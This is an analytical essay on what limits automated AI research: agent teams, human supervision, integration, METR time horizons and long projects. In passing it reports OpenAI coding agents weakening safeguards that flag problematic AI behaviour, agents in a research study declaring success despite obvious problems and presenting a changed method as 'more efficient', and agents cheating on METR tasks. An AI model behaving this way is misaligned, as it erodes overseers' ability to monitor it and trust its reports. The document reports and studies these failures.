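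In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between catching enough cases and staying within the budget. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and catching 27 of the 28 would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

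Teams tended to write programs that caught fewer cases than those written by single agents. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7, and only about one point lower with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't have larger gaps on every task. When agents recommended news articles and had to avoid spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A laboratory therefore can't tell how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or even from how a team behaved on a different task.

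Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Using another model to read the agents' transcripts, they found that teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Teams that did discover this were also less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

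The individual agents are hard to blame, because developers train them to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote others' code whenever it disagreed would cause other problems.

Having someone review the work didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models.

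The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification before dividing up the work and to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. Together, these changes brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. The safety lead restored testing and repair, while the specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in general.

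A low safety score doesn't mean a team wrote bad code, since a program that misses more patients also costs less to run. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. Still, the same lapse could easily spoil an ordinary experiment. If eight agents each build part of it and none runs the whole thing on real data, a bug in how the parts connect can go unnoticed even if each agent does its part well.

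### Human attention and approval

A lead agent can take over much of this coordination, but somebody still has to supervise the lead. The number of agents that one person can supervise depends on how long they work between questions. If an agent works for time t and then needs a person's attention for time a, that person can keep at most

1 + t/a

agents busy. If agents work for two hours and then need ten minutes of attention, the limit is 13. The real number will be lower, because switching between projects takes time.

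Better agents can work for longer without help, which raises t. If they work for four hours at a time, the limit rises to 25. But an agent produces more work in four hours, and if checking it takes 20 minutes instead of ten, the limit is 13 again. Better agents free up human attention only if the time they can work alone grows faster than the time it takes to check their work.

Checking seems to take more effort when the work is harder. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. Few of these scientists were running many agents, so the exact share probably doesn't apply to AI companies.

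OpenAI's mathematical results had a similar problem at a larger scale. The company withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others on the same day, and more corrections followed later in October. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge in AI research could likewise require laboratories to spend more of their time on replication and review.

Approval limits research differently from attention, because it takes little time but has to come from a particular person. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude found and fixed a fault in a pipeline, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the engineer has gone home, the fix waits until morning, however fast the model is. A company could remove this delay immediately by letting agents deploy their own fixes, though it may have good reasons not to.

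### How OpenAI moved its compute in August 2026

OpenAI's restrictions that summer are a useful case because they suddenly made one kind of work harder and left the chips free for other work. On August 7, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, and it then required researchers to run the model in more secure environments.

Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that the other models had started with about three times as much computing power as the Astra-class ones, so the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed.

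OpenAI moved that much compute in a week, which suggests that allocation isn't a slow step there. OpenAI says the pattern fits reports from its researchers, who found other uses for chips they could no longer use for restricted work.

Those other uses may have been less valuable. Before August 7, someone presumably thought the Astra experiments were a better use of those chips than the experiments that replaced them. The loss could have been small if there was a long queue of good ideas, or large if the most important work needed the best model. A chart of total chip use would look almost the same in both cases. The episode is also weak evidence about AI's ability to allocate compute, since people at OpenAI still set the priorities.

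### Cheap copying and coordination

There is a good argument that agents will eventually coordinate much better than people, because they can copy knowledge easily. A new employee may need months to learn how a laboratory works, while a thousand agents can read the same guide at once. If one agent discovers that a certain setting crashes the cluster, it can add a line to the guide, and no other agent needs to repeat the mistake. Large teams of agents have already done impressive work, such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

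The strongest evidence for this view comes from another experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, in which patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. Teams of Opus 5 agents booked the urgent patient in time, and found a new slot for whoever lost theirs, in 70.5% of cases. Adding three instructions, which is quicker than changing the habits of a human organisation, raised this to 95.3%. A single agent without those instructions achieved 84.3%.

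But the same experiment shows that sharing information can help very little. In one version, the facts about each patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed to book an urgent patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when their agents had only the shared notes and calendar, but 69.5% of the time when the agents could also message each other.

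A laboratory can start ten agents from one agent's memory, but it is much harder to combine what those ten then learn into a single memory. The agents have to write summaries, as people do, and the summaries leave things out.

I think easy copying will help a great deal with briefing agents, but much less with deciding which jobs matter or who should check the overall work. A good instruction can be copied to every agent instantly, but somebody has to find it first. The clinic needed a rule against fobbing patients off with alternatives, the code release needed an order of priority, and the sepsis program needed a safety lead. In each case, human researchers studied how the agents were failing and worked out what to tell them.

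## Integrating separate results into one working model

When several agents have each found an improvement, someone still has to combine the improvements into one model. A change that worked alone may clash with another team's change or lose its benefit in a larger model. Even if it does neither, its code may be good enough for one experiment but too messy for other people to build on. Mistakes are also more serious at this stage, because a fault that would ruin an afternoon's small test can waste weeks of a core training run.

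### Two good changes that clash

Go back to the team that sorts training data from easy to hard. Suppose another team has changed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the model changes in response to each batch of data. Schedules usually start with large updates and end with small ones, and this team's version shrinks them sooner. Both teams measure how much computing a small model needs to reach a given score. (The figures are invented.)

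| Changes in the run | Computing needed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Sorted data | 94 |
| New schedule | 95 |
| Both | 97 |

If the changes didn't affect each other, the combined run would need about 89 units (100 × 0.94 × 0.95). It needs 97, so the two together save less than either does alone. The hard examples now arrive when the updates are already small, so the model learns little from them. Both teams reported their results correctly, so rechecking the separate experiments wouldn't have revealed the problem. Keeping the updates large for longer may fix it, but someone first has to work out that the schedule is the cause.

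A laboratory can't test every combination of changes. Twenty changes make 190 pairs and more than a million possible subsets. One shortcut is to merge everything and look for a bad change only if the result disappoints. If one change out of 16 is bad, a researcher can find it in four runs by repeatedly testing half of the remaining candidates. But if two changes are harmful only together, a random split will put them in different halves slightly more than half the time, and then both halves will look fine. Someone who understands how the changes work might guess the right pair immediately and avoid most of the search.

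An improvement made for older models can also harm a new model's performance. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave an example in an interview before the release of GPT-6 Astra (summarised by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁*). OpenAI had spent part of the year writing "skills", guides that showed its models the right way to do things inside the company. Some of them made Astra perform worse because it could find better ways of working than the guides described.

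Gains from small experiments sometimes carry over to full-size models. The Muon optimizer, a method of updating a model during training, did well in a contest to train a 124-million-parameter model as fast as possible on eight chips. Developers have since used it in frontier-scale models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. However, Moonshot, which built Kimi K2, reported that some of the model's internal values grew out of control in larger runs with Muon, so the company had to add a step to limit them.

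### From a proposed change to a model in use

Integration starts with code review. At the leading companies, agents write most of the changes and now also comment on them, but people still have to decide whether a change belongs in the shared code. Safety is one reason to keep people in that role. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in an October 2026 incident report that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Such a change could pass every test of whether a model trains properly.

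The next step is to test all the accepted changes together. Agents can write and run these combined tests, although Srinivasan's sepsis experiment suggests that a team of agents may never run the complete program unless one of them has that job. People are most useful for choosing which combinations are worth the computing power.

A scaling check then trains the merged version at several sizes. Suppose it saves 6% of the computing needed to train the smallest model, 4% for a model that needs ten times as much, and 2% for one that needs a hundred times as much. The trend suggests that the saving will disappear at a thousand times. But if each measurement could be off by two percentage points, the real saving might be a steady 4%. An agent can run the tests and fit the trend, but at OpenAI people still judge whether to risk a large run on the result.

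Brockman said that Astra was OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the processors used for AI. In a run on 100,000 GPUs, a wrong setting that nobody notices for a day wastes 2.4 million GPU-hours. An agent can make such mistakes less likely by comparing the settings with those of earlier runs, which takes minutes, but a company still has good reason to want a person's approval before committing that many GPUs to a run.

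Once the run has started, someone has to watch it and fix problems. Crashes are the easier kind because they are easy to notice. The system also regularly saves a copy of the model, so a crash loses only the work done since the last copy. Agents are already good at tracing crashes, as Anthropic's case of the obscure debugging flag showed.

Silent faults are worse, because every day of training after the fault may be wasted. Suppose that after a crash the system starts reading the training data from the beginning again. This would do little harm if the data were in random order, but if it were sorted from easiest to hardest, a half-trained model would go back to the easiest examples. The run would continue, and the model would appear to improve because those examples are easier to predict. To catch this, an agent would have to know that the data was sorted, know how the restart works, and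 be suspicious of the apparent improvement. A person would then have to decide whether to go back to an earlier copy of the model and throw away the work done since.

The last step is serving the finished model to users. A design that trains well can be too slow or too expensive to serve, so engineers may have to rewrite the serving code or ask for a different design. Serving code also affects training, because laboratories typically use it in reinforcement learning to generate the model's many attempts at a task. The model then learns from the attempts that score well. If the serving code calculates slightly different probabilities from the training code, the model learns from an inaccurate record of its own behaviour.

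### Why monitoring goes better than serving code

OpenAI's estimates of unaided success, 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code, cover August 1 to October 18, 2026.

One likely reason for the gap is that monitoring has clearer signals. A training run produces a steady stream of numbers that an agent can compare with those from earlier runs. Some monitoring tasks may also be easy because nothing is wrong. If 70% of checks were on healthy runs and an agent got all of those right, it would score 79% while catching only 30% of the real problems. Whether this could have happened depends on how OpenAI scored checks on healthy runs.

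Serving code must simultaneously give the right answers, respond quickly, fit in the chips' memory, cope with heavy traffic and work with the rest of the system. If an agent met each of these five requirements 76% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five only 25% of the time. So an agent could be about equally good at each part of both jobs and still show a gap as wide as the one OpenAI found.

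Task length could also contribute to the gap between monitoring and serving code. In October, agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, 11 percentage points lower than their rate on tasks half as long. If every doubling in length lowered the completion rate by 11 points, the gap would correspond to about five doublings, as from 15 minutes to eight hours. A quick look at a training run and a day spent rewriting serving code could easily differ in length by that much.

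Unfamiliar private code is a weaker explanation. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, which is also private, even though models learn to program largely from public code. Brockman's story about the guides supports this, since Astra apparently needed less instruction in OpenAI's habits than its developers had assumed. The more important difference is probably that a repair has an obvious goal, which is to make the broken thing work as it did before.

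Even with a 79% success rate, an agent would still need an engineer on call during a core training run. If a run had ten incidents and the agent handled each correctly 79% of the time, it would get through all ten only about 9% of the time. This estimate is crude, because an agent can often try again after a mistake.

### Slop and repairs

In interviews that The Rundown AI describes, OpenAI researchers complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. Both problems are especially harmful during integration. Poor code makes every later change to the same files slower and riskier. Poor judgement can let a useless change into the merged model, where its effect is much harder to isolate than in a separate test.

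Agents still need a lot of steering on long tasks. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. But agents are getting better at working alone. Their unaided success rate on tasks of this length has risen from 13% in March, although changes in what researchers delegate may explain some of the rise.

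Falling attendance at OpenAI's help sessions is the best evidence that integration may not limit automated research, because fixing broken experiments takes much the same skill as finding out why a merged system fails. The team that stopped holding them now spends the time on other improvements to its systems, so automating repairs has also freed some of the people who know those systems best.

This evidence covers only integration problems that start with a visible failure, such as a crashed job, where the researcher knows to ask for help. When two changes partly cancel each other out, the researcher may see only a slightly disappointing score and so have no reason to ask an agent or a colleague about it.

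### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Most coding benchmarks count a task as done if the code passes automated tests. People who maintain a shared codebase also want code that is readable, comes with its own tests and documentation, and doesn't break anything else.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares how often an AI agent's code passes tests with how often it is ready to merge. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. It passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and found none ready to merge.

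Four of those 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had problems such as bad formatting, and two had other code quality faults. One also had an error in its main function that the tests missed.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version starts with three checks that the inputs are of the right type, which the project's own version doesn't have. The checks make no difference when the inputs are valid, so the function would still pass ordinary tests. But the project has eight million lines of code, and its maintainers have to care about every unnecessary line.

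METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an agent's submission ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Twenty-six minutes is about a third of the average time the original developers took. So an agent whose work always needs fixing could still save a lot of time, as long as reviewing it doesn't take too long. METR based its estimates on a comparison with the developers' own solutions and considered them very rough.

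METR's earlier study provides limited evidence because it tested only one model, with a fairly basic agent set-up, on two projects with unusually strict standards. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their own projects, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software, and the models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025.

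The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests that the review was harsh and that such decisions vary a lot. After adjusting for this acceptance rate, METR found that maintainers would still reject about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

The two studies' results, "none" and "half", are more consistent than they look. If maintainers accepted half of all changes that passed, they would still reject four in a row one time in 16. The first study's tasks were also much bigger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the second study. Longer changes give reviewers more to object to.

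If the one-half figure held generally, a model that scored 60% on a benchmark of this kind would produce code that maintainers would accept about 30% of the time. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the reviewer's comments and try again. A score based on tests alone is still a reasonable way to compare how well models make code work, but it is a poor guide to how much human effort is needed to integrate that code into a shared system.

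### Ordinary engineering or a lasting limit?

Agents seem likely to learn to write maintainable code. In METR's 2026 study, Claude Opus 4 had nearly the same acceptance rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were due to code quality alone rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models, which suggests that quality depends partly on how a company trains its models.

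Acceptance by maintainers seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, which could mean the gap was widening. But when METR included only models that were the best available on release, the difference fell to about 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, so the gap could easily have been narrowing instead.

More recent evidence favours the optimists. Early-2025 models slowed experienced developers down in a METR trial, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes newer data in which AI speeds developers up. METR can't say by how much, because some developers refused to take part or kept out tasks that they expected AI to speed up and didn't want to do without it. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research were improving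 rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

How long this gap lasts depends partly on training. Developers have relied heavily on automatic tests to reward models for good code, so models may be weaker at whatever the tests don't measure. METR suggests that the gap is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if language models can judge those other qualities well enough to provide a reward. AI companies also have large records of code changes that their engineers accepted, rejected or sent back, which should be good training data. If agents eventually do all the maintenance, some human standards may stop mattering, but METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely because readable, well-tested code becomes more useful as a project grows.

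Choosing which changes to combine is harder to learn because there are fewer examples. A company might review thousands of code changes in the time one core training run takes, and a disappointing run rarely has a single obvious cause. This part of integration resembles research taste and is the most likely to still need people once agents can write excellent code.

An AI could practise by merging changes in thousands of small models and learning which kinds of changes tend to clash. That would probably work for clashes like the one between the sorted data and the new schedule, which appear in models of any size. It would help much less with problems like Muon's, which became serious only in larger runs.

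## Keeping a project on course for weeks or months

Some faults appear only in a large training run, which may come months after the choice that caused them. Fixing such a fault depends on knowing what the choice was, why someone made it and what else relies on it. People remember much of this, while an agent has to find it in notes or work it out again.

### What a long project adds to a string of tasks

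Suppose the team with the sorted training data has three months to get it into the next model. In week one, the team decides to rank examples by length, because length takes almost no compute to measure. Length is a crude guide to difficulty, and the team plans to replace it before the large test. In week five, a new colleague takes over the code. In week seven, the lab decides to train the next model mainly on long documents.

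None of this makes any single task harder, but it can still make the project fail. Somebody has to remember that ranking by length was a stopgap, and the new colleague has to learn which results depend on it. After week seven, somebody has to notice that nearly all the data now counts as "hard", so the plan no longer makes sense. An agent that missed this and carried out the original plan perfectly would deliver well-tested code that nobody needed.

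Agents also hand work over far more often than people do. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent on a long project regularly has to summarise what it has done and continue from the summary. If each summary kept 98% of the details that matter, about 55% would remain after 30 summaries. Saving everything to files avoids that loss, but the agent then has to know which file to open.

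A long task is different from many short ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

### How errors compound

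Longer projects need much higher reliability at each step. If a project has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result, the project succeeds 36% of the time (0.95^20). With 99% reliability per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
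| 500 | Almost never | 0.7% | 61% |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly suggested that early agents failed because they struggled to string many steps together, though they often seemed to have the skills for each step.

The calculation understates the success rate of an agent that can find and fix its own mistakes. Suppose the agent still makes a mistake in 5% of steps but catches and immediately fixes four out of five of them. Uncorrected mistakes then remain in only 1% of steps, and the success rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%, just as it would if the agent made one-fifth as many mistakes.

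Repairs take longer if the agent finds the mistake late. If it discovers at step 15 that step 3 was wrong, it may have to redo everything in between. The agent also can't repair a mistake it doesn't recognise. If it misunderstood the goal at the start, its later checks will probably rest on the same misunderstanding, so the work will pass all of them.

### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time, usually half. METR estimates it as follows:

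1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a good score by cheating, and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

The curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

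where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one-half. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

In METR's data, failures also cluster by task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts at about a third, failed all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have failed all six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Many of its failures therefore came from something particular to the task rather than a slip along the way, and trying again wouldn't have fixed those.

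METR's standard tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. They leave out much of the work of keeping a real project on course, because the goal doesn't change halfway through and there are no colleagues to consult. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

The human times also come from newcomers. A contractor who has never seen the code may need two hours for something its usual maintainer could do much faster. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

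Some of the tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that METR released in 2024. Each has a numerical score that the agent or person tries to raise. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents gained less from extra time, even though they could use the score to check their progress.

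Agents then improved so quickly that METR ran short of tasks they couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, and new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old margins of error. But the larger set soon ran short of hard tasks too. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR employee, reports that the set had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

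METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at about 16 hours. That was already near the limit of what METR could measure, since METR's website warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

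### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new estimates on November 20, based on a set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

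The METR employee had anticipated something like this. After seeing the February results, they no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

Agents did much worse on work that called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that when models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's researchers judged none of them useful, and that models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

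The test-design result matters more for AI research, because a laboratory needs good evaluations to know whether its changes are working. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring and predicting how a model might score well without having the ability being tested. An agent that can't do this well may still work productively for a week towards a target somebody else chose, but be a poor choice to set the next week's target.

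Measurement is getting harder partly because longer tasks take more human work to calibrate. Timing five people on a 40-hour task takes 200 hours of work, compared with five hours for a one-hour task. An evaluator with a fixed budget will therefore have fewer long tasks and fewer human attempts at each. If an agent solves four out of five very long tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

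Relying on estimates instead of timed attempts saves work but adds uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

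So the speed of improvement is better established than the claim that an agent can do a week's work. But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest contractors tended to attempt the hardest tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Scoring is the other difficulty. A computer can score thousands of attempts at a programming task overnight, but METR's researchers had to read the AI-designed tests. Experts can also disagree about whether a design is useful, but not about whether a program runs.

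### Success by task length at OpenAI

OpenAI's unaided success rates, as EconoTimes gives them, come from its researchers' real work, so they avoid some of the artificiality of METR's tasks.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures allow a rough test of how errors compound. If agents made mistakes at a constant rate and never fixed them, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. An agent that completed 46% of the shorter tasks would complete only 21% of the longer ones, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. For March, the same calculation predicts 5%, but the agents completed 13%. Success therefore falls with length much more slowly than this simple model predicts.

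One possible reason is that agents can repair their mistakes. Another is that failures at OpenAI cluster by task, as they do in METR's data. Researchers may also hand over long tasks only when they expect an agent to succeed. All three probably contribute, but the published figures aren't enough to separate their effects.

In March, agents succeeded at 23% of three-hour tasks. If October's success rate kept falling by 11 percentage points with each doubling in task length, it would reach 23% at about 12 hours. That is about two doublings in seven months, or one every three to four months, which is close to the pace METR found. A change in the kinds of tasks that researchers delegate could explain part of the gain, so the match may be a coincidence.

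The time horizons themselves differ much more than their growth rates. By the same rough method, OpenAI's agents in October would have succeeded half the time at tasks lasting a little over two hours, about 18 times shorter than METR's figure of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds an even wider gap at 80% reliability. Using a general index of AI ability, he estimates a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. This is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate from Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

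These comparisons are good evidence that METR's horizon is not the length of work an agent can do unsupervised in a laboratory, but they exaggerate the difference in ability. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from another index, not a METR measurement. If OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who already knows its systems, two hours of that person's work could take one of METR's contractors much longer. Real work also includes requests that are unclear or impossible to fulfil, which lower the success rate on both short and long tasks, so an agent may be unable to reach 80 per cent reliability at almost any task length, however capable it is.

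People have also done much of the steering. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention. At that rate, a project of 30 such tasks would need somebody to step in during at least 15 of them. The report doesn't distinguish between answering an agent's quick question and telling it that it is solving the wrong problem. If most interventions are quick answers, better notes could remove the need for many of them.

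### Four attempts at a whole research project

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to take machine-learning projects from idea to paper with as little human help as possible. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and outlines. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the papers. All of them shared a folder of files that served as the project's memory.

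The agents generated up to 15 ideas in each of three fields by combining pairs of existing papers. AI reviewers narrowed these down, and Trehan and Chopra chose four after asking the researchers who wrote the original papers what they thought.

| Project | How far it got | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Getting agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners | Failed while running the experiments | Used familiar software despite instructions; drifted from the plan |
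| Planning in simulated worlds with random events | Ran, but failed evaluation | Replaced the method with a simpler one; poor experimental design |
| A new way to train a model that simulates its surroundings | Ran, but failed evaluation | Drifted from the plan after an error in the comparison method |
| Detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's safety training | Finished paper, accepted | Lost track of earlier decisions; relied on familiar defaults |

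The finished paper reported that the proposed detection method didn't work well and explained why. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Most of the paper's reviewers gave it a borderline acceptance.

The second project shows how an agent can abandon a goal without deciding to. It was meant to combine two particular methods, but training was so slow that it hit a time limit with only 1% of the steps done. The agent treated the slowness as a bug, switched to a simpler and more common method, and described the new version as more efficient. The new code ran but no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift, and it affected all three failed projects.

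They name five other recurring failures:

- falling back on popular tools and datasets from the training data, even when told not to
- losing track of earlier decisions, settings and completed work
- declaring success despite obvious problems
- lacking the practical knowledge that published papers leave out
- designing experiments that couldn't answer the question

Several of these failures make the others harder to catch. In one case, the comparison method performed 95% below its published results, which made any comparison with it meaningless, but the agents continued. The agents that evaluated results tended to read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs, so they adopted its optimism, and a second check adds little if it starts from the same mistaken summary.

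Better records helped with memory. Trehan and Chopra had the coding agent keep its settings in one file and write a log at the end of each session. But the logs and other files multiplied and became hard to manage. When the agent wrote the paper, it relied on recent files and neglected the original idea, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

Trehan and Chopra rated the successful project at least 95% AI-generated in its design, execution and writing, but people made most of the decisions about whether to continue. People also chose the idea, and the agents dealt with some degenerate output only after someone pointed it out. The system had an agent for deciding whether to revise an idea after a failure, but it seldom ran because people usually stopped the failing experiments themselves.

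The study covers only four projects and has no controlled comparisons, so it can't show how common each failure is or which remedies work. Its models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer simple mistakes, such as installing an outdated library. Failures of judgement look more persistent. In the more recent study based on unpublished NeurIPS papers, agents could do the engineering but were still bad at noticing when an approach had failed.

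### Do longer horizons carry over to open-ended projects?

Agents have already completed some very long projects with a clear specification. The METR employee's post mentions a web browser, a C compiler and a port of a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Unlike in research, an agent that drifts off course in these projects soon finds out, because it can check, for example, whether a compiler handles a test program correctly.

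METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which gives some reason to expect progress elsewhere too. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI improves at open-ended research at the same rate but from a lower level, it would reach the same horizon later. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an 18-fold gap would mean a delay of about 15 months, and a thousandfold gap about three years.

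It may not improve at the same rate, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a recent acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes it easy to reward a model for correct ones. Epoch AI warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. Long research projects are especially hard to train on in this way, because it can take months to find out whether a decision was good, and even then the result may have had other causes.

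Companies could work around part of this problem by learning from researchers' corrections. Each time a researcher tells an agent that it has drifted, the company gains an example of a project going wrong and its correction. OpenAI must have many such examples from tasks that take a few hours. It will have far fewer from projects whose goal became wrong after two months, which are the cases where agents most need practice.

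Memory and repair therefore seem likely to carry over well, since a compiler project requires both. Knowing when to change the goal is much less likely to carry over, because a well-specified task never requires it.

People could keep supplying that judgement, which might take only a few hours a week at today's pace. They would be needed more often as agents got faster. If a project needs a human decision after every 40 hours of work at human speed, and agents work ten times as fast, someone has to make a decision every four hours, including at night.

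## Whether these limits show in the measured pace of progress

If choosing experiments, managing agents and integrating results already limit the pace of AI research, faster coding would barely make models improve faster. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code as they used to, but the company's models would still improve at about the old rate. The overall pace of improvement is a useful test for these limits because it depends on every step of the work, including steps that nobody can measure separately.

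METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the closest anyone has come to running this test inside a leading AI company.

### What METR measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined effort equalled about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

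The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast AECI has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
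| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

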